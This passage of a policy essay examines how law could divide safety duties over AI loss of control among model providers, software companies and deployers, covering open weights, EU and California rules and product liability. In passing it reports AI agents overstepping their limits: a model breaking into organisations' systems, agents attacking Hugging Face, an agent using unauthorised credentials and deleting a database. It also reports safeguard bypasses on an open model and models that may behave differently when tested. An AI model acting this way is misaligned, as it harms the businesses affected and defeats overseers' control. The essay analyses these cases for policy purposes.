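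Bargaining over revenue can leave the specialist worse off. When Laufer and colleagues let the companies choose the split that maximises their combined profit, a minimum of 0.49 raises the generalist's share from 50% to about 88% and leaves the specialist with no profit. The generalist now contributes 0.245, almost as much as before, but final safety still falls to 0.49. Their simulations suggest that a minimum can also backfire under other common ways of bargaining.

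Both companies are better off with suitable legal minimums than with no regulation, as the last row shows. Each would gain if the other invested more, but once the revenue split is fixed, neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so unless the law requires it.

The result assumes that both companies receive some of the revenue and that both would contribute to safety without a rule. It also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, that everyone can measure safety, and that the regulator strictly enforces the minimum. The general proof uses squared costs, though Laufer and colleagues expect it to extend to similar cost functions. The model also has only one generalist. If there were several competing generalists, a specialist might switch to one that left it less work. The paper is theoretical and has no data on how often real companies behave this way.

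When applied to loss of control, the game's least realistic assumption is that the specialist can make up for whatever the generalist leaves out. A software company can add an approval step, but it can't retrain a model hosted by someone else, however much it spends. In the game, a specialist that couldn't reach the minimum would drop out, so the generalist would have to invest in safety to keep its revenue. A demanding standard for deployers might put the same pressure on real model providers, but only if the software company or its regulator noticed that the model fell short, and a dangerous propensity can go undetected in every test that either can run. The specialist in the game is more like a company that has downloaded a model's weights and can retrain it.

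## What changes when the deployer holds the weights?

Suppose the furniture wholesaler's IT department downloads an open-weight model and builds the bookkeeping agent on it. The wholesaler is then both the system provider and the deployer. It can retrain the model and inspect its internals, and no outside company can change the model or switch it off. The model provider loses most of its influence once it publishes the weights.

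### Steps that move and steps that vanish

Opening a model's weights lets anyone, not just the model provider, retrain their own copy, and it ends the provider's ability to withdraw the model from everyone. AISI describes this loss as permanent, because people can remove the safeguards, pass copies on and run them on private systems. Hedlin (2026) likewise notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that a developer has no "kill switch" for a model that others have downloaded.

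| Step | Model provider, after release | Company that holds a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the model | Can publish a new version, but nobody has to install it | Can retrain its own copies |
| Inspecting the model | Can study its own copy | Can study its copy without asking anyone |
| Monitoring use | Cannot, unless a user sends it records | Can see every request, reply and chain of thought |
| Suspending a user | Cannot | Can, for its own staff and customers |
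| Stopping the model | Cannot | Can stop every copy it runs, but no others |
| Recalling the model | Can only issue a warning | Can delete its own copies |

Other steps hardly change. A payment limit at the bank works whichever model is behind the agent, and so does a backup.

Stopping every copy depends on knowing where the copies are. OpenAI took ten days to find and shut down every version of its research model, all of them on its own computers. A wholesaler with one agent on one machine could do this more easily than a software company that runs altered copies for 1,000 customers.

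Many businesses use open-weight models without holding the weights, because they pay a cloud company to run the models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights in August. The cloud company can monitor use and suspend accounts, as the provider of a hosted model can, but it did not train the model and may know little about its faults.

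### How far behind open models are

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched the open model's score on a broad index of capabilities.

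Other measures show a larger gap. Barry, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the lag in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. An older analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 8–10 months on tests with private questions but 4–6 months on tests with public ones, so public scores may understate the lag. Raschka also points out that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

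A provider can monitor and withdraw a model it hosts, but this protects against a given level of capability only temporarily. Within about three to seven months, someone releases the weights of a comparable model, which no one can then withdraw.

### Why the weights do not reveal propensities

If the wholesaler holds the weights, it can read the model's full chain of thought and run as many trials as it can pay for. It can record the model's internal activations, or restart a run halfway through with altered evidence, as Anthropic did when it investigated Claude Mythos 5. It also knows that nobody will replace the model between the trial and live use.

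But no known method can reliably predict from a model's weights what it will do in every situation. Even with the weights, finding rare failures takes tens of thousands of runs, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Anthropic had the weights of Mythos 5 all along, but did not learn how reckless the model could be until the model had broken into real organisations' systems.

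Knowing what a model was trained on would help explain its behavior, but published weights rarely come with that information. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires.

Altering the model makes verification harder. Once the wholesaler has fine-tuned its copy on old invoices, the provider's published test results no longer describe the model the wholesaler is using. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues knew of no technique for bounding in advance how much fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour. They also note that a model's propensities can change while its capabilities stay the same. The wholesaler could confirm that its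 agent still reads invoices correctly without noticing that the agent has become more likely to use a stray password.

### The EU's one-third rule

A company that alters a model enough can become the provider of the modified model under EU law. The AI Act does not specify how much alteration this takes, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) proposed a test. Under this test, the company becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification used more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

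If a model was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 10^26. The software company downloads the model and fine-tunes it for bookkeeping with 10^24 operations, which removes the safeguards that made it stop and ask. The company has used 1% of the threshold, so by this measure it does not become a provider.

Even 10^24 operations is ten times the amount above which the Commission generally treats a newly trained model as general-purpose, and far more than a company needs to change a model's behaviour. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). For a model that uses 55 billion parameters at a time, fine-tuning on 100 million tokens therefore takes about 3.3 × 10^19 operations, one three-millionth of the threshold.

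The threshold also rises with the amount of computation used to train the original model, so companies have the most freedom to alter the models that required the most. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that companies that don't know the original figure can instead use one third of the Act's general thresholds. For a systemic-risk model, the general threshold is 10^25, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10^24. If a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a company that knows this can therefore use 30 times as much computation to modify it before becoming a provider as a company that doesn't.

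The software company could still lose the argument. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) stresses that one third is only an "indicative criterion" and that other evidence may show a significant change. The European Commission could reasonably argue that removing the safeguards from a systemic-risk model changes its systemic risk. The guidelines also leave open whether several rounds of fine-tuning count together. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

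A company that did become a provider would have duties only for its own modification, mainly to document the changes and the new training data. Orrick adds that if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes the modified one is too, so the company would also have to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

### What the original provider still owes

The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some duties, including giving documentation to companies that build on the models. This exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. The model in the example, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, is a systemic-risk model, so its provider has the same duties as it would for a hosted model. But the provider may never hear about an incident on someone else's computers, and it could not retrieve the copies if the AI Office ordered a recall.

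It is unclear who is responsible for the missing safeguards, because the guidelines do not address alterations below the threshold. Orrick infers that responsibility stays with the original provider, except perhaps where the company that altered the model sells it under its own name. If Orrick is right, the original provider would be responsible for a change it may not know about, since the Act does not require the company that altered the model to report it.

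Orrick recommends solving this by contract, with duties to report changes and a right to audit. That could work for a negotiated licence, but it would hardly work for weights that anyone can download. Strict terms could also disqualify a model from open-source status under the Act, although the Commission accepts reasonable safety restrictions on the model's use.

The software company still has the duties of a system provider if its agent is high-risk, as it would be with the credit feature. If the agent only does bookkeeping, the company could remove the safeguards without taking on the duties of a model provider or those for high-risk systems.

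### The same company under SB 53

California's SB 53 probably leads to the same result. It counts operations from both the original training run and later fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10^26, so the software company's version, at 3.01 × 10^26, is a frontier model.

That does not make the software company a frontier developer. The statutory text, which CounselStack reproduces, counts the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model. The software company has used 10^24 operations, 1% of the required amount, so on the more natural reading it has no duties under the Act. A lawyer could reply that the clause refers back to the definition that adds the original run to the fine-tuning. On that reading, anyone who fine-tuned the model even slightly would become a frontier developer, which legislators who wanted to spare small companies probably did not intend.

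The company that trained the original model remains a frontier developer. Publishing the weights counts as deploying the model, because the Act's definition of deployment includes making a model available for modification and copying. The developer therefore has to publish a transparency report when it releases the weights.

The developer must report fewer kinds of incidents once others run the model. Deception that causes no harm is reportable only if it subverts the developer's own controls or monitoring, and the developer neither controls nor monitors a downloaded copy. If the bookkeeping agent deceived the software company in the same way, the deception would not meet this condition.

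### Stricter tests before release

A provider can't take back published weights, so a legislature could require more of the provider before release. In July 2026, Anthropic called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban on open models and wanted test results to settle whether open models are more dangerous than closed ones. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need China's agreement.

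Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the US government's voluntary testing framework applies only to closed models. For loss of control, this exempts the wrong group, because a company can still withdraw a closed model if the tests miss a problem, but it can't recall open weights once others have downloaded them.

Tests of an open model should also cover what others are likely to do to it. Testers could try to remove its safeguards and record how much work that takes. Some safeguards are much easier to get past than others. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers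 work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, and they were testing for misuse. A release test for loss of control would also have to measure the model's propensities, and those measurements are uncertain.

### Duties triggered by changed behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest measuring how much an altered model's behaviour has changed, which could tell regulators more than the amount of computation used. Their preferred method scores both models on several broad capabilities and adds up the differences:

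d = |O₁ − A₁| + |O₂ − A₂| + … + |Oₙ − Aₙ|

Here O₁ and A₁ are the original and altered models' scores on the first capability, and so on. If *d* exceeded a certain limit, the altered model would count as new. The researchers leave policymakers to set the limit.

Suppose the original bookkeeping model scores 4, 3, 5 and 4 on four capabilities, and the fine-tuned one scores 4, 3, 5 and 4.5. The difference of 0.5 comes entirely from a small improvement in one skill. The missing safeguards add nothing to the difference because the model's capabilities are otherwise the same, so this method would overlook the loss of safeguards, the change that matters most here.

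The study's other method compares the two models' answers question by question. It could detect lost safeguards if the questions included situations such as an expired login. The researchers leave adding propensities to the scores for future work. This would be difficult because measured propensities vary so much between scenarios. Every company that fine-tuned a model might also have to test it, whereas under the compute rule nearly all of them need only do a simple calculation.

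### Duties on cloud hosts

The largest open models need specialised hardware, which many businesses would have to rent from cloud companies. The law could give those companies some of the tasks that a model provider can no longer perform. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) describes firms that provide access to models as "often best positioned" to act on misuse and security threats.

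A cloud company that runs the model itself sees the requests and replies. It could watch for signs of a control failure, suspend an account, and stop offering a version with a known fault. A company that only rents out machines does not know what runs on them. It could verify its customers' identities and shut down a machine when someone reports a runaway agent. To do more, it would have to look at its customers' data, and Hedlin notes that keeping data private is one reason businesses run their own models.

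Some businesses can run a model on their own hardware, without a host. Mozilla found that the best model able to run on a single server scored ten points below the top score on a capability index, and the best model able to run on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below it. A company could therefore avoid a host's checks by accepting a weaker model.

In mid-2026, according to Lawfare, the Trump administration was considering an order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order would do little to reduce the risk of loss of control, because a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how it tends to behave. A host could avoid the liability by switching to an American open model that the government had not tested either.

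### What advocates of open models object to

In July 2026, Microsoft led an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, against broad restrictions on open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories, including NVIDIA, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The first signatories included Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which have a commercial interest in open models because they publish or distribute them.

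The letter argues that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while open weights let many researchers look for faults and develop safeguards. This is a real advantage. METR could study Anthropic's models only on terms that Anthropic agreed to, whereas nobody needs permission to study a downloaded model or to publish the results. However, an outsider who finds a fault in an open model cannot correct it in everyone's copies, while the provider of a hosted model can correct a fault for every customer at once.

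Advocates of open weights also value independence from a few companies. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A bookkeeping agent built on either model would have stopped working, however well it behaved. The defence contractor Palantir later advised customers to use open weights so that they could "control their fate", according to Lawfare. Whoever can recall a dangerous model can also cut off a safe one. A business can reasonably want to be free of that power, but if it runs its own copy, it has to be able to stop the model itself.

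Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that some critics, including David Sacks, suspect stricter scrutiny of open models would mainly protect the companies that sell closed ones. That is a good reason to set the same capability threshold for open and closed models and to exempt weaker models, as Anthropic itself proposes.

The software developer antirez argues that the greater danger lies inside the closed labs, where staff work with new models before testing is finished. He writes that open models come out after testing and after similarly capable closed models have been in use for some time. The attack on Hugging Face supports his point about the labs. The later release of open models is less reassuring, because a model's propensities depend on its own training. Months of experience with Claude Fable 5.1 are weak evidence of whether Kimi K3.1 Pro, which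 is about as capable, would use a password nobody gave it.

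## How could duties be divided between the parties?

A legislature can also divide duties among the provider, the deployer and the companies between them. Under this layered allocation, each party is responsible for the preventive steps it can take. In the bookkeeping case, the model provider would be responsible for training and testing the model, the software company for the agent's tools and approval steps, and the furniture wholesaler for its logins and payment limits. Few people would dispute these assignments, but the proposals differ over who is responsible for steps that several parties could take, and who pays when a failure has several causes.

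### Three proposed rules

Teichmann would assign duties by four principles: control over the AI's design or use, the ability to foresee harm, benefit from the AI, and capability, meaning the expertise, resources and technical access needed to act. Suppose the model tends to use any credential it finds. The model provider controls the training, can test for this tendency and employs people who can correct it, so control, foreseeability and capability all favour assigning the duty to the provider. Benefit may favour assigning it to the wholesaler. If only £500 of the wholesaler's £6,000 subscription reaches the model provider, while the wholesaler saves a bookkeeper's salary, the wholesaler gains more from this agent than the provider does.

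Teichmann does not rank the principles, but he uses only control and capability to decide whether the original provider or a company that fine-tuned the model should fix a fault. This makes sense for preventive duties, because making money from an agent does not help a company repair it. Benefit is a better guide to who should pay. In Teichmann's example, a bank that saves money through automated credit scoring should spend some of the savings on complying with the rules.

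Reed and colleagues would keep the deployer primarily responsible and give its suppliers duties based on how much they contribute to the risk, what they know, what they control and how able they are to prevent harm. They put the deployer first because it controls the setting in which the AI acts on its behalf, even though it cannot control everything the AI does. A regulator would know to start with the deployer but would have less guidance about suppliers. For example, if the model provider knew of a fault and the software company could have contained it, the four factors do not determine how much each should have done.

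CERRE, a think tank, proposes dividing duties differently before and after a product goes on sale. Before then, one company, such as the system provider, could take primary responsibility for compliance, so that several companies do not repeat the same checks. Afterwards, every company in the chain would have to share the information that others need and help to resolve incidents. Companies can check for expected risks in advance, but once people use the product, harm may come from something nobody expected, so CERRE thinks cooperation might then matter more than clear roles.

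The release date is a poor basis for dividing duties over loss of control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before release, and no separate system provider could have checked the research model behind most of the damage. Holding one company responsible for the model and another for the product would make more sense. CERRE also accepts that agents make the deployer more important. The deployer sets the agent's goals, environment and limits, so it is well placed to choose safeguards.

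Microsoft funded the research by Reed and colleagues, and Microsoft and Amazon were among the members that gave CERRE's paper support or input. Both companies sell AI services, so they have an interest in where the duties fall. However, both proposals would give suppliers more to do, so neither simply favours them.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore offers an official example that resembles the rule of Reed and colleagues. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build the agents or buy them. It has four parts:

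- limit the risks in advance, by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's access to tools and data;
- make people meaningfully accountable, for example by defining the points at which somebody must approve an action;
- use technical controls, such as testing, throughout the agent's life;
- help users to act responsibly, through information and training.

This would help the wholesaler because it directly covers the bank login and the approval step, whether or not the agent assesses anyone's credit. But voluntary guidance for deployers cannot make a model provider correct its model or disclose a known fault.

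### Reaching suppliers through their customers

A regulator can put pressure on suppliers without regulating them directly. Reed and colleagues describe how the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does this when a financial firm outsources its computing. The firm must make sure its supplier discloses developments that could materially affect the service, cooperates with the FCA, and gives the firm, its auditors and the FCA access to data and premises. Although the duty falls on the firm, suppliers that want its business have to accept the terms, and many now offer contracts written for financial customers.

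Banks can demand access to a model provider's premises because they are valuable customers, but a wholesaler that pays £6,000 a year cannot. Teichmann suggests that the EU's AI Office publish recommended contract clauses, which would at least save small companies from drafting their own. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist promises about agents in any case, because an agent's unwanted actions are hard to predict.

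UK law goes further for suppliers that the financial system depends on. The Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the system or confidence in it. The company must then submit annual self-assessments, carry out scenario tests and incident exercises, and undergo a yearly review. Reed and colleagues expect the major model providers to become candidates for designation once financial firms rely heavily on their models. They also warn that foreign governments may object, and that model providers could face contradictory rules from many national regulators.

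### Why splitting the bill can fail

The way the law divides liability affects which companies take precautions, as a simple example shows. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100 to outsiders. The provider can buy a safeguard for 3 that cuts the risk to a fifth, and the deployer can buy one for 0.4 that halves it. The total cost is the expected harm plus the cost of the safeguards:

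- neither safeguard: 0.10 × 100 = 10
- the deployer's alone: 0.05 × 100 + 0.4 = 5.4
- the provider's alone: 0.02 × 100 + 3 = 5
- both: 0.01 × 100 + 3.4 = 4.4

The best result is for both companies to act, but a law that makes each pay half of any harm does not achieve this. The deployer buys its safeguard, which is cheap enough to be worthwhile whatever the provider does. The expected harm is then 5, of which the provider pays 2.5. The provider's own safeguard would reduce its share to 0.5, saving it 2, but the safeguard costs 3, so the provider does not buy it. The total cost is 5.4, which is higher than if the provider alone had to pay for all the harm.

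No other way of dividing the harm gives both parties enough reason to adopt their safeguards either. If the deployer has already adopted its safeguard, the provider's prevents expected harm of 4, so the provider must bear more than 75% of the harm to justify spending 3. If the provider has already adopted its safeguard, the deployer's prevents expected harm of only 1, so the deployer must bear more than 40% to justify spending 0.4. The two shares would have to add up to more than 115%.

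The law can avoid this problem by giving each company a separate duty to install its own safeguard. A company that complies pays nothing. If only one company breaches its duty, it is liable for the whole harm, and if both do, they split the liability. Each company then has a good reason to install its safeguard. When the deployer complies, the provider can spend 3 to avoid an expected liability of 5. When the provider complies, the deployer can spend 0.4 to avoid an expected liability of 2.

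| Rule | Provider acts? | Deployer acts? | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | No | No | 10 |
| Provider pays for all harm | Yes | No | 5 |
| Deployer pays for all harm | No | Yes | 5.4 |
| Each pays half | No | Yes | 5.4 |
| Separate duties, full liability for breach | Yes | Yes | 4.4 |

The example assumes that both companies know these figures, can afford to pay for the harm and care only about their expected costs. It also assumes that the law requires the right safeguards and that victims always sue after a breach. When both companies comply, the victims bear the remaining expected harm of 1.

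The most important assumption is that courts can observe whether each safeguard was in place. If courts detect only a fraction *q* of the provider's breaches, the provider's expected liability falls from 5 to 5*q*, so it has a reason to comply only if *q* is above 60%. For the deployer, the threshold is 20%. The provider's breaches are probably also harder to detect. A bank's records would show whether the wholesaler had set a payment limit, but even expert evaluators struggle to judge whether a provider has trained a model carefully enough. This is another reason to define the provider's duty by steps an inspector can check, such as running specified tests and keeping the results.

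### Joint and several liability in the EU

Victims may also not know which company caused the failure. Under joint and several liability, a victim can claim the whole loss from any liable company, and the company that pays can then seek a contribution from the others. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies this rule to defective products, which now include software. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

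Suppose the wholesaler operates in the EU and its agent also controls the warehouse gate. The agent closes the gate on a visiting customer, whose medical bills and lost earnings come to €60,000. The customer must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but does not have to show that anyone was careless. If the software company and the model provider are both liable, the customer can claim the full €60,000 from either, so the model provider has to pay it all if the software company is bankrupt.

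The software company would be liable as the manufacturer. The recitals in the September 2024 text of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treat software as a product, even when customers use it over a network, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The recitals do not mention providers of general-purpose models. But the definition of a component covers intangible items and connected digital services, so the model provider is probably liable as a component manufacturer if a fault in the model made the agent defective. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the customer can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

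The wholesaler is not liable under the Directive merely for using the agent. It would count as a manufacturer if its own IT department had built the agent, or if it had substantially modified the product and put it into service. Otherwise, the customer would have to sue it under national law, for example for negligence. The Directive therefore divides liability among suppliers and leaves out the deployer. Even if the wholesaler had carelessly switched off a safety sensor, the suppliers of a defective agent would owe the customer the full amount, although national law might let them recover some of it from the wholesaler. A court can reduce the award only if the injured person was also at fault.

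A supplier cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person, so the liability caps in standard terms would not affect the customer's claim. Contracts can still affect how the companies divide the cost among themselves. For example, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree not to seek reimbursement from that company. This does not help the small company that sells the wholesaler its agent, because it is the one building another company's model into its product.

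Joint and several liability makes victims more likely to be compensated, but its effect on safety depends on how the companies divide the loss between themselves, which the Directive leaves to national law. If courts always divided the loss equally, a company in the provider's position in the numerical example would still have no reason to buy its safeguard. It would have a reason if courts charged the whole loss to whichever company had left out a safeguard.

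### Which losses count

The Directive compensates only natural persons, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The customer's injury, including medical bills and lost earnings | Yes |
| Damage to the customer's car | Yes, unless the customer uses it only for work |
| The customer's family photos, deleted by an agent | Yes, but there may be no loss to compensate if a free backup exists |
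| £40,000 that the agent sends to the wrong company | No |
| The wholesaler's sales records | No |
| A company's costs after an attack like the one on Hugging Face | No |

PocketOS could not have used the Directive to claim for its deleted database, because the firm is not a natural person and the data was for professional use. The Directive also excludes pure economic loss, such as a misdirected payment. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a business selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. It also reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by its agent. Most of the control failures of 2026 therefore fall outside the Directive, though it would apply if a defective agent injured people.

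Other kinds of liability are still available. For example, the wholesaler could sue the software company for breach of contract, subject to any liability cap in the contract.

### Proof and defences

The Directive makes it easier to prove a case against a company that holds most of the evidence. Once the customer has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes this if the product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the customer may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

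It can also rely on several defences, of which four matter most for loss of control:

- **The product was never on the market.** A manufacturer is not liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A model that escaped from an internal test and injured someone could fall outside the Directive for this reason.
- **Nobody could have discovered the defect.** The manufacturer must show that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to find it. This could excuse a provider whose model had a rare propensity that no known test would reveal. It should not excuse a provider that skipped an available test, because the standard is what was discoverable, not what the provider knew.
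- **The defect came from the design of the larger product.** The model provider might argue that its model was safe enough and that the agent was defective because the software company left out an approval step.
- **The defect arose later.** This defence does not cover defects in software, or a lack of necessary safety updates, that are within the manufacturer's control. The provider of a hosted model can update it at any time, so the defence will rarely help.

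The Directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the software company builds such a model into its agent, it is liable for the model's defects, and whoever released the model is not. That leaves only the software company to sue, and it may be the smaller of the two.

### The state of national law

The Directive does not apply directly, so each of the 27 member states has to adopt its own law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that three had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 had prepared drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and five had made no known progress. Some will have adopted laws since then, as Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to do in the autumn. But on 4 December, Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria's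 parliament had still not received a government bill.

The national laws will also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026), a survey, found that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden planned to keep the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Finland's draft left it out. A provider whose model had an undetectable propensity might escape liability in Germany but not in Finland. Germany and Slovakia had also left out the rule on reimbursement by small software makers. Germany considers the rule unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows agreements about reimbursement.

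A second directive, the proposed AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue for fault. If a company had breached an AI Act duty meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, a court would have presumed that the breach caused the harm. This would have moved EU law closer to the last row of the numerical example by attaching liability to a particular company's breach. Teichmann relies on the proposal to explain how the Act's duties would lead to compensation, but the European Commission had already withdrawn it in 2025.

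Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the rules to cover testing and development, which would help someone injured by a model that was never on the market. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. However, the fines in the Act do not compensate people who are harmed. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Socialist member Brando Benifei about how difficult it is to assign responsibility along the AI supply chain, a problem that new liability rules would have to resolve.

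### When everyone is responsible

The main objection to layered allocation is the problem of many hands. Each company may assume that another will act, and each can blame the others afterwards, as PocketOS and Railway did over the deleted database. Reed and colleagues describe a harder case, in which every company makes a reasonable choice but the choices interact to cause a failure, so nobody is fully to blame.

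Giving one company all the duties does not solve this, because a company also consists of many people. At OpenAI, a warning that one team had seen did not reach the leaders who needed it. Reed and colleagues cite a similar finding by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, that in the first year of the new online safety rules, many services did not clearly identify who was responsible for assessing their risks. UK financial regulation deals with this by making certain senior managers personally responsible. For an agent, that person should have the authority to stop it, so it should not be the clerk who approves payments.

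The best remedy between companies is to define each company's duties precisely. Under a general duty to "prevent loss of control", companies are tempted to wait for someone else to act. If the law instead requires the software company to build in approval for new payees and the wholesaler to set a payment limit, whether one company has breached its duty doesn't depend on what the other does, so neither can use the other's breach as an excuse.

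CERRE's rule for the period after release is weaker in this respect, because every company would have to ensure that it and all the others had the information they needed. If a warning failed to arrive, it could be hard to say which company had broken the rule. CERRE recognises part of the problem, noting that the AI Act's monitoring rules do not specify what happens to a company that withholds information. It recommends clearer enforcement and a way to settle disputes.

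But precise duties can become outdated. CERRE notes that AI supply chains change often, and that some exist only for a single request, as when one company's software calls another's. A law can allow for this by basing duties on what a company does instead of what kind of company it is. For example, a company that issues credentials could be required to offer a way to limit them, and a company that stores data could be required to allow time to undo a deletion. Railway would have had both duties in the PocketOS case, even though it was neither a provider nor a deployer of the AI.

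### Passing on reports of failures

Companies can prevent some failures only if they hear about earlier ones. Another Railway customer lost a storage volume 11 days before PocketOS did. If Railway had been required to warn everyone with the same set-up, PocketOS might have moved its backups in time.

CERRE notes that the AI Act does not require providers of general-purpose models below the systemic-risk level to exchange information about serious incidents with the companies that build on or use them. Teichmann's model clauses would partly fill this gap by requiring providers to tell customers about newly discovered risks and help correct them. He also proposes that providers of systemic-risk models track important uses so that they can issue warnings quickly, as in a product recall. Customers also need to report incidents to providers, since the wholesaler may be the first to notice a misdirected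 payment.

A reporting duty can discourage companies from looking for problems. Reed and colleagues observe that a company that monitors carefully produces evidence against itself, while one that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. The law therefore has to penalize ignorance too, for example by treating missing logs as a breach in themselves. The Product Liability Directive already does something similar by letting courts presume a defect when a company has not disclosed evidence.

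Companies may also fear revealing trade secrets, especially to customers that compete with them, and publishing a flaw could help attackers. CERRE suggests borrowing a practice from cybersecurity, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the company that can fix it and gives it some time before telling the public.

### A default party

Some duties will be unclear however carefully lawmakers write them, so the law also needs a default party, which must act, or pay, until it can show that the duty belongs to someone else. In EU data protection law, this party is the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Reed and colleagues give the example of the Dutch tax authority, whose automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and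 that the cause was a poorly understood AI model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence because an organisation that chooses to use such a system is responsible for how it uses the output.

Reed and colleagues' rule would make the deployer the default party. This is convenient for outsiders, because a supplier whose payment goes astray knows the wholesaler but may never have heard of the company that made the wholesaler's agent. For faults inside the product, the software company is a better default, because it chose the model, designed the tools and deals with both the model provider and the wholesaler. The wholesaler could be the default party for its own accounts and settings, and for the whole agent if it built the agent itself.

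A default party will sometimes pay for a failure it could not have prevented, such as one caused by several reasonable choices combining in a way nobody could have foreseen. Making the software company pay in such a case compensates the victim and gives the company a reason to find out what happened. If it must also report the cause, other companies can guard against the same combination. After a catastrophe, that information would come too late, and the default party would probably be unable to pay.
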